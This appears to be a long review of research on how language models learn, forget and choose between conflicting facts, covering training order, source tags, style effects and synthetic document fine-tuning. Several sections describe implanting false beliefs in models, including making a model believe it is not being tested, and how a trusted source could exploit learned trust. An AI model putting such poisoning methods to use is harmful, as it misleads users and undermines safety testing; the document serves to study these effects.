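Suppose a famous study found that a treatment works, and a large randomised trial now finds that it doesn't. Later research contradicted seven of the 34 famous studies that Ioannidis could compare with suitable evidence, so the older study has a reliability of about 0.79. The effect of a treatment doesn't normally change, so s is also about 0.79. The trials of established treatments suggest an r2 of 0.92. The true r2 may be lower, because some of the reviews used to estimate it may have included the trial they were checking, but the newer trial is still more likely to be right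 if r2 is above 0.79.

Suppose a systematic review from two years ago conflicts with a new small study. Of the 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005, 93% were up to date when they appeared and 77% still were two years later, so s is 0.77. If the new study is about as reliable as the first studies in neurology that Dumas-Mallet and colleagues examined, it would detect 64% of real links and correctly find no link in 70% of cases where none exists. The calculation uses 0.70, the figure more favorable to the new study.

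| Conflict | s | r2 | Newer report right | Older report right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous study, then a large randomised trial | 0.79 | 0.92 | 75% | 25% |
| Two-year-old review, then a small study | 0.77 | 0.70 | 41% | 59% |

The second result depends on what counts as out of date. Half of the reviews needed updating after 5.5 years, which gives an s of 0.5, and the small study would have a 70% chance of being right. But many of those updates concerned the size of an effect or a new warning about harm. If a review is out of date only when its main conclusion no longer holds, the 4% of Cochrane updates that changed a conclusion suggest an s of about 0.96, and the small study would have only a 9% chance of being right.

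## Training experiments: does the fact learned last win?

Each training step adjusts a language model's parameters to make the current text more probable, without weighing conflicting texts by the reliability of their sources. The model's answer to a question is the result of many such steps. To see how this affects conflicting facts, researchers have trained models on them in a chosen order. The models often answer with the later fact, but later training also makes them lose earlier facts that nothing has contradicted.

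### The same records in two orders

Zhao and Zhu gave each of their invented people 1,000 records spanning 2000 to 2024. A typical person changed university three times and employer ten times. The researchers trained models of 110 million, 350 million and 682 million parameters on five passes through the data. They then tested the models with dated questions, where any value the person had in the named year counted as correct, and undated questions, where only the latest value did.

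Models trained on each person's records in chronological order did well on the period they had just been trained on and badly on the others. In each pass through the records, they learned the facts of 2005, forgot them while learning those of 2010, and so on. Models trained on the same dated records in shuffled order could answer questions about every period, even during the first pass.

The chronological models lost the earlier years even when every record began with its year. Zhao and Zhu attribute this to how much the year helps a model predict the records at each point in training. Suppose A headed a company until 2019 and B has headed it since. A chronological stretch of training might contain records from 2010, 2011, 2012 and 2013, all naming A. A model can predict them all by always answering A, so it gains nothing by using the year. A shuffled stretch might contain records from 2010,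 2021, 2014 and 2023, naming A, B, A and B. A model that ignores the year can then do no better than give each name a probability of 50%, while one that uses the year can be right every time.

The researchers measure this benefit as *conditional mutual information*:

benefit of the year = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

I is the fact in question (who heads this company), Y is the year and V is the answer. H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer when the year is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the year is known. In the chronological stretch, both terms are zero. In the shuffled stretch, the first is one bit and the second is zero, so knowing the year removes one bit of uncertainty.

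In the biographies, consecutive records of the same person give the same value about 99% of the time in chronological order, but only about 20% of the time after shuffling. The year provided at most 0.01 bits of information per record in a chronological stretch and 0.69 bits in a shuffled one. Over the whole dataset, the year is equally useful in both cases because shuffling doesn't change the records. But each training step uses only the current records, and when these are in chronological order, relying on the year barely improves the model's predictions.

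The year in a question still affected the chronological models' answers, but much less than it affected those of the other kind of model. Zhao and Zhu measured this by copying internal signals from a run on a question about 2024 into a run on the same question about an earlier year, and recording how far the answer moved. The chronological models have the latest value but no usable record of when it held.

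### Questions without a year

Shuffled models do badly when a question gives no year. The researchers tested this with biographies and with invented software documentation, in which 25 version numbers take the place of years. They trained some models from scratch, and gave others a second stage of training after a first stage on shuffled records. In one arrangement the recent records came in order, mixed with or following a shuffled history. In the other, the same records were all shuffled. The table shows how often models of 110 million parameters gave the latest value:

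| Data and training | Recent records in order | Everything shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Software, trained from scratch | 98% | 26% |
| Software, second stage of training | 99% | 76% |
| Biographies, second stage of training | 93% | 22% |

The biography model scored 25% before its second training stage, not much better than picking at random from the values a person has had. A random pick would be right one time in four for a university that changed three times and one time in eleven for an employer that changed ten times.

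The method also worked on Gemma-2-9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter model. Zhao and Zhu trained it further on 5,324 real facts that change over time, such as who coaches Tottenham Hotspur. Its accuracy on undated questions rose from 42% to 98%. The extra training also included dated, shuffled records of the past, which raised accuracy on questions about past years from 40% to 99%. But on similar facts left out of the extra training, the model now gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the past-year questions it had previously answered correctly.

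Order helped this much because the researchers put each person's current record last. If they had presented the recent records in reverse order, the model would presumably have learned an outdated employer. The software experiment gave the same results with version numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on calendar time. A developer who trains a model on a newly scanned archive after this year's news can't expect any benefit from the order.

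### Overwriting without weighing

Zhao and Zhu also measured how quickly a model learns a new fact. If a model associates a person with Google, for example, they might train the model on a sentence that names PepsiCo instead, stopping as soon as PepsiCo becomes the more probable answer. Chronological models needed 27% to 58% fewer steps than shuffled ones to replace a fact. Among the largest models trained without years, chronological models needed 49 steps and shuffled ones needed 118.

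The number of steps depends roughly on two quantities:

steps ≈ initial gap / speed

The gap is the difference in log probability between the old answer and the new one. The speed is how much of the gap each step closes. The researchers estimate the speed from how strongly the parameters respond to the new sentence at the start. Predictions made this way had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual number of steps. The gap was similar in both kinds of model, but the initial response was 1.4 to 2.8 times as strong in the chronological ones.

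A model that learns quickly from new training data will pick up mistakes as well as corrections. The people in this experiment don't exist, so PepsiCo is no truer an answer than Google. It replaced Google because training continued until it did.

Repeated training on one sentence is like the repeated staring in Garber's objection to Field. Each step raises the probability of PepsiCo again without any new evidence. The total increase depends on the number and size of the steps, which the developer chooses, and neither is evidence of where the person works.

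To test whether a model weighs two claims, an experiment could vary the quality of their sources while keeping their order and number of repetitions fixed. If the model does weigh them, the claim from the better source should win more often, even when the model learned it first. Zhao and Zhu varied the order and the presence of dates but gave every record the same kind of anonymous wording, so their results can't show that a model weighs claims this way.

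### Web pages in order of date

Real training data are messier, because a fact may appear in thousands of documents and old pages stay online. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained 6-billion-parameter models on Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web snapshots. They trained one on snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in date order and another on snapshots from 2020 to 2024 in shuffled order, using 2.5 trillion tokens for each. The two models did about equally well on tests of general ability.

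The researchers then asked more than 7,000 questions such as "Who was the head coach of the Charlotte Hornets in 2024?", varying the year. They tested the chronological model after each year of data, and it always did best on the year just before its data ended, but it had lost some of its knowledge of earlier years. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020, and scored close to chance on 2024, although its data included that year. Fabre and colleagues suggest that shuffled training favors the facts with the most copies in the data, which are often older facts because they recur in one snapshot after another.

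Chronological training did not make the model reliable about recent facts. Given the right answer for 2024 and one wrong answer, it chose the right one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison between the two models is also imperfect because their data cover different years. Some of the chronological model's lead on 2024 may come from 2025 pages, which contain facts about 2024 and were not in the other model's training data.

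Later training can also strengthen older facts. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six existing models on web pages collected after the models' original data ended. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and five also improved on questions about earlier news. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new snapshots had never appeared before. The rest were pages that had been collected before, so the new data repeated many old facts. In such data, the last text a model is trained on about a company may well be an old page.

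The overall improvement combines gains and losses on individual questions. After the extra training, OLMo2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, switched from wrong to right on 26.0% of true-or-false questions about earlier news and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Some of these changes may be luck, because a model that is guessing will sometimes switch from the right answer to the wrong one without losing any knowledge.

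### One fact followed by ten others

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught models made-up facts one at a time. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They merged the changes from each fact into the model's parameters before teaching the next.

They used two methods of teaching. *Repeated statements* give the same sentence again and again in two fixed formats. *Varied examples* present the fact in 24 ways, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a particular situation, and contrasts with what people normally believe. In the main test, a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, learned one fact and then ten others. The researchers repeated this with 24 different first facts and chose the teaching method separately for the first fact and the ten later ones. The table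 shows how often the model still answered questions about the first fact correctly:

| Method for the first fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The way the first fact was taught made no clear difference to how well the model retained it. Teaching the later facts with varied examples instead of repeated statements raised retention of the first by about 38 percentage points. In a longer test with twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen when every fact was taught with repeated statements, and 46% when every fact was taught with varied examples.

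The later facts were separate inventions and made no claims about the first one. Learning about another metal gives a reader no reason to change their mind about Zorvathine, and the wording of the training text is even less relevant. Yet that wording largely determined whether the model retained the first fact.

O'Neill and colleagues point out that training on one repeated sentence changes the parameters more than the same number of steps on varied examples. The larger change may account for some of the extra forgetting, so the result doesn't show that variety itself protects older facts.

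### Lost access and erasure

A model that no longer gives an old answer may have lost the fact, or may still hold it in a form that ordinary questions don't bring out. O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of forgotten facts by measuring the log probability the model gave to a plain statement of each one. Learning a fact raises this number. If it rose from −60 to −20 during the original lesson and later fell to −32, the model would have kept 70% of the increase.

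After being taught twenty facts as repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In the median case, the statement of that fact had kept about 69% of its original increase. Of the model's wrong answers in these cases, 69% contained material from a fact it had learned later. For example, it might answer a question about Zorvathine with something it had since learned about another subject.

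This suggests that the model had lost access to many of these facts without erasing them. The evidence is indirect, because a model can assign a sentence a fairly high probability and still be unable to use it to answer any question. The researchers did not show that they could recover the missing answers.

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence and an explanation. The researchers trained a small model on two groups of invented people until it had learned all their facts. Each group had a separate list of possible answers. For example, people in Group 1 might come from Boston or Lima, and people in Group 2 from Oslo or Cairo. The researchers then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from Group 2's list.

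Recall of Group 1's facts collapsed before the model had learned much about the new people. As training on the new people continued, recall partly recovered, although none of Group 1's records appeared again. It then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly and steadily without collapsing first.

The collapse happens because all the questions about home towns have something in common, and at first the new lessons all push the model towards Oslo and Cairo. This also shifts the internal representations of the old facts, so Oslo outscores Boston for somebody from Boston, but the model still represents the differences between people from Boston and people from Lima. Later, the model has to rely more on what is specific to each person to tell the new people apart, and training partly reverses the shared shift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted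 this shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The researchers found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Removing one direction from the change to each block of parameters brought back most of the old facts, but removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Without this intervention, the model recovered old facts when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products, whose type is a clue to the manufacturer. The researchers tested only one such model and expect this unaided recovery to be weaker on real data.

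In the small model, the answer about a person from Boston could change from right to wrong and back again while the training data included nothing about that person. A test halfway through would have suggested that the model had rejected the old fact, even though it had received no evidence against that fact.

### Contradictions that damage unrelated facts

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) compares teaching a model facts that add to what it has learned with teaching it facts that contradict it. The researchers first taught models 2,000 facts, then added 1,000 compatible ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-2 small, an early language model, had about 93% accuracy on the first 2,000. Accuracy stayed above 98% when the researchers changed only parts of the network that earlier training had used little.

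The researchers then taught the models statements that contradicted the 1,000 added facts. Accuracy on the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions, fell sharply, to below 60% even when only 10 to 100 facts were changed. Restricting updates to little-used parts of the network no longer protected the original facts. Two larger models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B, showed the same pattern.

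Clemente and colleagues' models behaved rather like the forgetful agent that postulate C2 rules out. Even when the later claim is true, a model that learns it by overwriting earlier knowledge may end up with fewer true beliefs than before.

The models in this study are old and the facts are simple, so the size of the damage may not be the same in current models. O'Neill and colleagues' invented facts also mostly contradict common knowledge. Qwen3-4B kept nearly half of its earlier facts when it learned them from varied examples, but its score on 100 unrelated test items, including mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81% to 62% over the twenty lessons.

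Developers could look for contradictions before training on them. Clemente and colleagues built simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity and the parameter changes a sentence would cause. The best one sorted statements into new, familiar and conflicting with 95% accuracy for a pretrained model, and over 99% for a model fine-tuned on the familiar facts. So a model's internal activity can reveal a conflict that ordinary training doesn't resolve. The classifier doesn't determine which claim is true, and would presumably flag an accurate report that a company has a new head as readily as a forged one. The researchers suggest that future systems keep both claims with their context, as people did with Pluto's old and new classifications when astronomers stopped counting it as a planet.

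### How long fabricated facts last

An earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model retains false material when ordinary training continues. The researchers inserted invented paragraphs into the fine-tuning data of PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion parameters. Each paragraph contradicted common knowledge in several places and appeared in 200 different wordings. After another 10,000 training steps on unrelated examples of following instructions, the model could still fill in key words of the false paragraph. It could still fill in some of them when it had been shown the paragraph only ten times.

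Here the earlier material survived, which looks like the opposite of what O'Neill and colleagues found. This may be because the later training consisted of ordinary tasks rather than a series of intensive lessons about new facts. It may also be because Sun and colleagues tested whether the model could continue the original paragraph, which is closer to measuring a statement's probability than to asking questions about it. O'Neill and colleagues also found that a statement's probability outlasted the model's ability to answer questions about it.

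The researchers also wrote two other versions of each paragraph, an ordinary one that used the same key words sensibly and one with its words in random order. The model forgot both faster than the original, which contradicted common knowledge. If a model kept facts according to their credibility, the ordinary version should have lasted longer than the original. The study used only five original paragraphs, so the pattern needs more testing.

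The false facts depended on a small share of the parameter changes, and Sun and colleagues almost erased them by periodically discarding the smallest 85% of all changes. This hardly reduced performance on the main task. A developer might use this method against false data planted in the training set, but it could also remove true facts that appear just as rarely.

A larger follow-up, *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. One text linked joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model was also more likely to describe human skin, sand and polluted water as vermilion. The researchers could predict this spillover from the probability the model gave the key word before training. When that probability was below about one in 1,000, the word usually spread to other answers,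 and above that it rarely did. Two changes to the training method cut the effect by 50% to 95%: adding text that introduces the surprising word more gradually, and discarding the largest parameter changes.

The model can assign a low initial probability to a word in a true report as well as in a fabricated one. If an unknown outsider really did take over a company, the outsider's name would be just as unexpected as a name a forger made up.

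## Can a model tell when, and from what source, it learned a fact?

Later training can replace an old answer without leaving any record of which answer came first. But a model sometimes keeps both claims. It would then need an internal trace of the order in which it learned them to pick the later one, or some knowledge of their sources to pick the better-sourced one. Training text doesn't supply the order, because no document states how far into the training run it appears.

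### A trace of training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for such a trace in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up string so the model couldn't rely on its pretraining. A typical example was "When was sjdhf born? 1st century BC". They then split the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on each group in turn, with five passes through each group's data.

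Next, they gave the model a question that it had not seen in training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They averaged these over everyone in a group to get one point per group, then drew an axis from the last group's point to the first group's. All six groups fell along this axis in the order in which the model had been trained on them. An axis based on only the fifth and sixth groups also put the earlier four in the right order.

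Four fine-tuning runs, each with its own made-up names, produced roughly parallel lines. The researchers suspect that their shared direction already existed in the pretrained model, since separate runs would be unlikely to create the same one.

The group averages lined up, but individual cases overlapped, so the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. They trained each probe on 80% of the people in two groups and tested it on the other 20%. Probes separated the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially early ones. Accuracy stayed at 50% when the model had learned all six groups mixed together from the start.

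A probe shows what an outside observer can read, so the researchers also tested whether the model itself could report the order in which it had learned the aliases. They took a model that had learned two groups of aliases, one after the other, and trained it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases they had left out of this extra training.

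The trace also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with a method that takes less compute. Probes on the Llama model reached about 85% accuracy. The trace didn't depend on repetition, because probes did equally well when the model saw every training example only once.

### Last exposure, amount of training or confidence

To test whether a group's position on the axis reflects the model's first or last exposure to it, Krasheninnikov and colleagues added a seventh training stage that repeated one of the six groups. That group moved to the "most recent" end, so position depends more on the last exposure than on the first. People absent from the training data were at the opposite end.

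The amount of training also affects how recent a group appears. When the researchers gave one group 15 passes instead of five, it moved further towards the recent end. They expect that a large enough difference in training would reverse the order of two stages. If so, an old claim that appeared thousands of times in training could look newer than a correction that appeared once.

Another result doesn't fit the idea that the probe detects last exposure. After the six stages, the researchers trained the model for 30 more passes on all the groups shuffled together. Every group was now equally recent, but a probe could still separate the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first few passes. Training may have left this distinction in place simply because it did no harm.

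The trace could also be a by-product of confidence, if a model is more certain about people it learned of recently. To check this, the researchers computed seven statistics on how certain the model's predictions were and six on the size and spread of its activations. For each set, they selected early and late people with matching values and trained new probes on them. If confidence explained the trace, the accuracy of these probes should have dropped to about 50%. At eight of the last ten positions in the question, they did about as well as probes trained on a random selection of the same size. Matching on measures based on the text the model then wrote lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions. Confidence may therefore account for some of the trace, but the cause of the rest is unknown.

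### From a trace to a choice between claims

A model may learn two conflicting claims about who heads a company. A trace that shows only when the model last learned about that company can't help it choose between them, so each claim would need its own trace.

In an experiment closer to this situation, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in both training stages but used different questions in each, such as birth date in one and occupation in the other. Probes identified which stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and this weak signal disappeared after mixed training.

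Suppose that exactly one of two conflicting claims is right, and that the later one is right 80% of the time. A model that always knew which claim was later could choose that one and be right 80% of the time. If it identified the later claim correctly only 60% of the time, it would be right in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of cases, little better than the 50% it would get by guessing.

None of the facts in these experiments contradicted each other, so the experiments can't show how a model would use the trace when facts conflict. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the data were much simpler than real training text. There is also no evidence that the models use the trace unless someone trains them to report it.

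In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on generated documents that all assumed some false claim, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F. They then told the models, which had no practice at reporting on their training, that their recent training had included false information and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when the question described the information as true. The training had made them mention the subject more in general, even in answers to loosely related questions. Mixing ordinary web text into the training reduced this effect. A model may therefore name something it learned recently only because training made it more likely to mention that subject.

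### Two claims in the same training data

If contradictory claims are scattered through the same stage of training, their order is little help in judging which is true, even if a model can detect that order. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied what happens inside models trained on such claims. They wrote two biographies for each of 1,000 invented people, differing only in the person's university or employer. They trained some models on both biographies of each person and others on only one.

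A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give at each one. They compared two versions of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, one of which was trained on contradictory biographies. Both versions' predictions became steadily more certain through the middle layers. In the last eight layers, the predictions of the version trained on contradictory biographies became less certain as rival answers gained probability, while the other version's became even more certain. Three other models showed the same pattern. The researchers found no component that settles conflicts in general, and their results suggest that separate parts of the network may store the two claims.

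### Formal style and agreement with the majority

An earlier study asked which features of a text help its claims win. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave each of 1,000 invented people two conflicting sets of personal details. Five texts in one style contained the first set, and five in another style contained the second. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on all of them, the researchers measured how often it gave a higher probability to the details from the first style:

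| Styles compared | First style preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

Formal and carefully spelled texts had an advantage, although both versions were fictional and equally common. The advantage of newspapers over novels was largest for birth dates (80%) and smallest for employers (55%). Within one model family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

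Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour texts with features that usually accompany agreement with other texts. To test this, they trained a model on reports from two groups of invented newspapers, A and B, which gave conflicting accounts of the same people. For some of these people, nine other texts supported A's version and one supported B's. For the others, the training data contained only the two conflicting reports. The model tended to favour A's version for this second set of people too. When the supporting texts were evenly divided, it had almost no preference.

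In another version, all the reports came from the same newspaper, and only the volume number differed. Reports in volumes below 1,000 agreed with most of the other texts, while those in higher volumes disagreed. The model learned to favour reports from the lower volumes, which in a real newspaper would be the older issues. So a model can learn from its data to treat signs that a claim is recent as evidence against it.

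Giving both styles equal support also removed the original preference for newspapers over novels, and giving novels nine times as much support reversed it. A model's preference for formal writing may therefore come from the texts it was trained on, and different texts could produce the opposite preference. All these experiments used fine-tuning on invented biographies, so they don't show how strong the preferences are for real facts learned in pretraining.

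### Learning which sources to trust

Agreement with the majority can mislead when many texts copy the same error. Whether a source's earlier claims turned out to be right would be a better guide. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to use a source's track record in this way.

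The researchers again replaced famous names with made-up ones. They wrote short definitions, such as one linking "xyz" to Cleopatra, and began each with one of two random strings, or *tags*. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers to the training questions, so the answers about "xyz" described a queen. Definitions with the second tag never matched the answers, so a definition might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about "abc" described somebody else.

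In a second stage, the model saw new definitions with the same tags but no questions that could confirm or contradict them. It later answered questions about the new names better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to take more from one source than from another, a process the researchers call *implicit meta-learning*. The effect was small, and in one family of models it became noticeable only at about one billion parameters.

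One possible explanation is that a training step on one text also changes the model's answers to related questions. After the first stage, a step on a definition with the reliable tag moved the answers further toward that definition than a step on one with the unreliable tag did. The researchers measured this difference but couldn't establish what caused it.

Learned trust can also outweigh direct evidence. In one variation, the tags correctly indicated which definitions to trust in 95% of cases. The model relied more on the few false definitions with the "reliable" tag than on the few true ones with the other tag, even though the training questions showed which were true. Someone who built up a good record and then lied would benefit from this. Oddly, in one test, definitions with a new tag had more influence than those with the reliable one.

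The model didn't necessarily retain which source a claim came from. When each definition began with the tag, followed by the made-up name and the real one, a linear probe couldn't recover the tag from the model's activations on a question about the made-up name. It could when the tag came between the two names. A model may therefore learn more from a trusted source without keeping a readable record of which claims came from it. If that source later proved dishonest, the model might be unable to identify which claims to doubt.

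Developers can add labels to documents. *Beyond URLs*, a 2025 paper on pretraining, reports that putting detailed information about a document before its text speeds up learning, while coarse labels make no noticeable difference. It measured general performance, not how models handle contradictory claims.

In a later, less encouraging test of credibility, Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all. The choice of sources made no difference to how readily models adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken adoption on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

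The researchers even put a notice at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief only in the most implausible claims. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still changed the models' answers. This result is consistent with the 2023 experiment, in which the tags repeatedly appeared with true or false definitions. A famous name or a warning may have little effect on training if the model hasn't learned to link it with the accuracy of other texts.

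Models have similar trouble with sources in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that models favor institutional sources but that repeating a less credible claim can reverse this. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models respond slightly more to a source's popularity than to its reliability.

### Random errors and consistent falsehoods

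Even if a model has no information about sources, the claims themselves may help it tell which are true. Correct solutions to maths problems follow the same rules, whereas careless mistakes are random. A model that predicts text well has in effect compressed it, because it can reproduce many statements from a few regularities. Random mistakes are harder to compress, so the model might favour the truth.

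Krestnikov tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) and no longer defends it as the explanation. For the main experiment, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The errors were random in some datasets, while in others a single false rule produced every incorrect solution to a given type of problem.

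Krestnikov measured how the model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the errors that the data generator could have made:

share of the correct solution = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible errors)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. Comparing the correct solution with a single error is misleading, because a model with no preference for truth can still rate the correct solution as more likely than any one error. If it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and splits the rest evenly among ten errors, each error gets 5%.

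The table shows the results for a model with 86 million parameters, and for larger ones that had to solve new problems:

| Incorrect solutions in training | 86 million parameters | 474 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 59.0% | 54.9% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| Errors that followed a learnable pattern | Not tested | 43.4% |

The models slightly favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over a consistent false rule. The second row is slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions are slightly shorter, which makes them more probable. At 86 million parameters, comparing the correct solution with only the error that appeared in the data would have given 77.6% instead of 59.0%. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference for correct solutions on these problems.

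In the last row, a digit in each problem determined which error appeared. The correct solution's share fell below 50%, but that solution was still more probable than the error the pattern selected. The model may have become less confident in the correct solution without favouring the false pattern.

Krestnikov tested the compression account directly by lengthening a false rule from one stored number to 64. If models preferred whatever takes less space to store, the correct solution's share should have risen as the false rule grew. At 86 million parameters, it instead fell from 55.6% with the shortest rule to 51.3% with the longest. The 55.6% is also an exception to the main finding, because the model favoured the truth over a consistent false rule. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Across the experiments, whether the model could predict the error from the problem mattered more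 than the rule's length.

When the errors were consistent, frequency outweighed correctness. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. Random errors had less influence. When each correct solution competed with four random errors, it kept a share of about 36%, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency alone.

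The same weakness appeared in ordinary text. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

### Which cues count as evidence

A model that scores near 50% against a consistent false rule may not be reasoning badly, since a reader given two complete and equally common systems of arithmetic, and no other information, would have no basis for choosing between them either. When the errors are random, however, someone who knew that correct solutions follow a single rule could identify them almost every time, so a model that does so only 59% of the time is making poor use of the evidence. But models are trained to predict their text, and when half the solutions are wrong,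 the best prediction gives the correct one a probability of just 50%.

Probability theory gives each of the cues some weight, but only under certain conditions:

| Cue | When it is evidence of truth | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later place in training | The order matches changes in the world, or later authors corrected earlier ones | An old archive or a forgery comes last |
| More copies of a claim | The copies come from independent sources | Many sites repeat one report |
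| Formal style | Careful publishers write this way | A forger can imitate it |
| Good past record | The source is still as accurate as before | The source starts to lie, or somebody captures it |
| Fit with a general pattern | Mistakes are scattered and independent | One false system produces all the mistakes |

A source's past record is the closest of these to reliability, which the rule for two reports uses. The 2023 experiment shows that training can teach a model to use that record, though only weakly. Style and number of copies are easier to learn from text but much easier to fake.

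None of the experiments on training order, style or source tags set a claim from a reliable source against a later claim from an unreliable one, so they can't show whether a model treats recency as evidence in itself. The tags from the 2023 experiment would suit such a test.

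## False material introduced late in training

Some researchers have trained language models on false material after true material. In one kind of experiment, they train a finished model further on a false claim and test how much it relies on that claim. In another, they vary when they introduce malicious data during training.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Slocum and colleagues taught models false claims by training them on generated documents, a method called *synthetic document fine-tuning*. One purpose is to improve safety tests, because a model that wrongly believes nobody is testing it may behave as it would in ordinary use.

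In the main experiments for *Believe It or Not*, the researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, one claim at a time. For each claim they used 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
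|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in earlier training |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

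The cutoff is the date when the model's original training data end. A claim about a later event doesn't conflict with anything the model learned earlier, whereas claims of the other three grades have to displace something it has already learned.

The researchers also tried stating the claim in the prompt and editing selected parameters directly. Direct editing mostly failed. A model counted as believing a claim if its answers fitted the false version better than the true one.

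### How deeply the models absorbed the claims

People use what they believe even when nobody asks about it, so the researchers gave the models tasks in which the false claim mattered only indirectly. For the claim about baking cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Both the fine-tuned models and those with the claim in their prompt usually relied on the false claim, although less often when it was egregious. The synthetic documents were all in English, but the fine-tuned models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

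The fine-tuned models also defended their claims in a four-turn debate, in which a second model pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often gave it up, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it and argued back with details from the synthetic documents. More time to reason made little difference. In a repeat of the experiment, Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice but chose 450°F.

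Belief in egregiously false claims was less robust. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. Across all 24 claims, the best predictor of the training's success was how likely the original model was to give the false answer to multiple-choice questions. This likelihood explained about 60% of the variation on most tests.

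For events after the cutoff, the researchers picked surprising real ones, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and used false versions in which they hadn't happened. The original model often favoured the false version before any extra training, so its agreement with that version afterwards is weaker evidence that the training worked.

To see how the models represented the claims internally, the researchers trained linear probes on ordinary true and false statements. These probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, and the facts those claims replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, then searched its activations for any single direction that separated truth from falsehood across all subjects. The resulting probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after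 the cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it.

The 20 true claims were meant to stop the probes from succeeding merely by detecting synthetic or recently learned material. Without them, the probes detected more of the false claims about events before the cutoff. Some of that improvement may come from detecting signs of late training, which a true correction would also leave.

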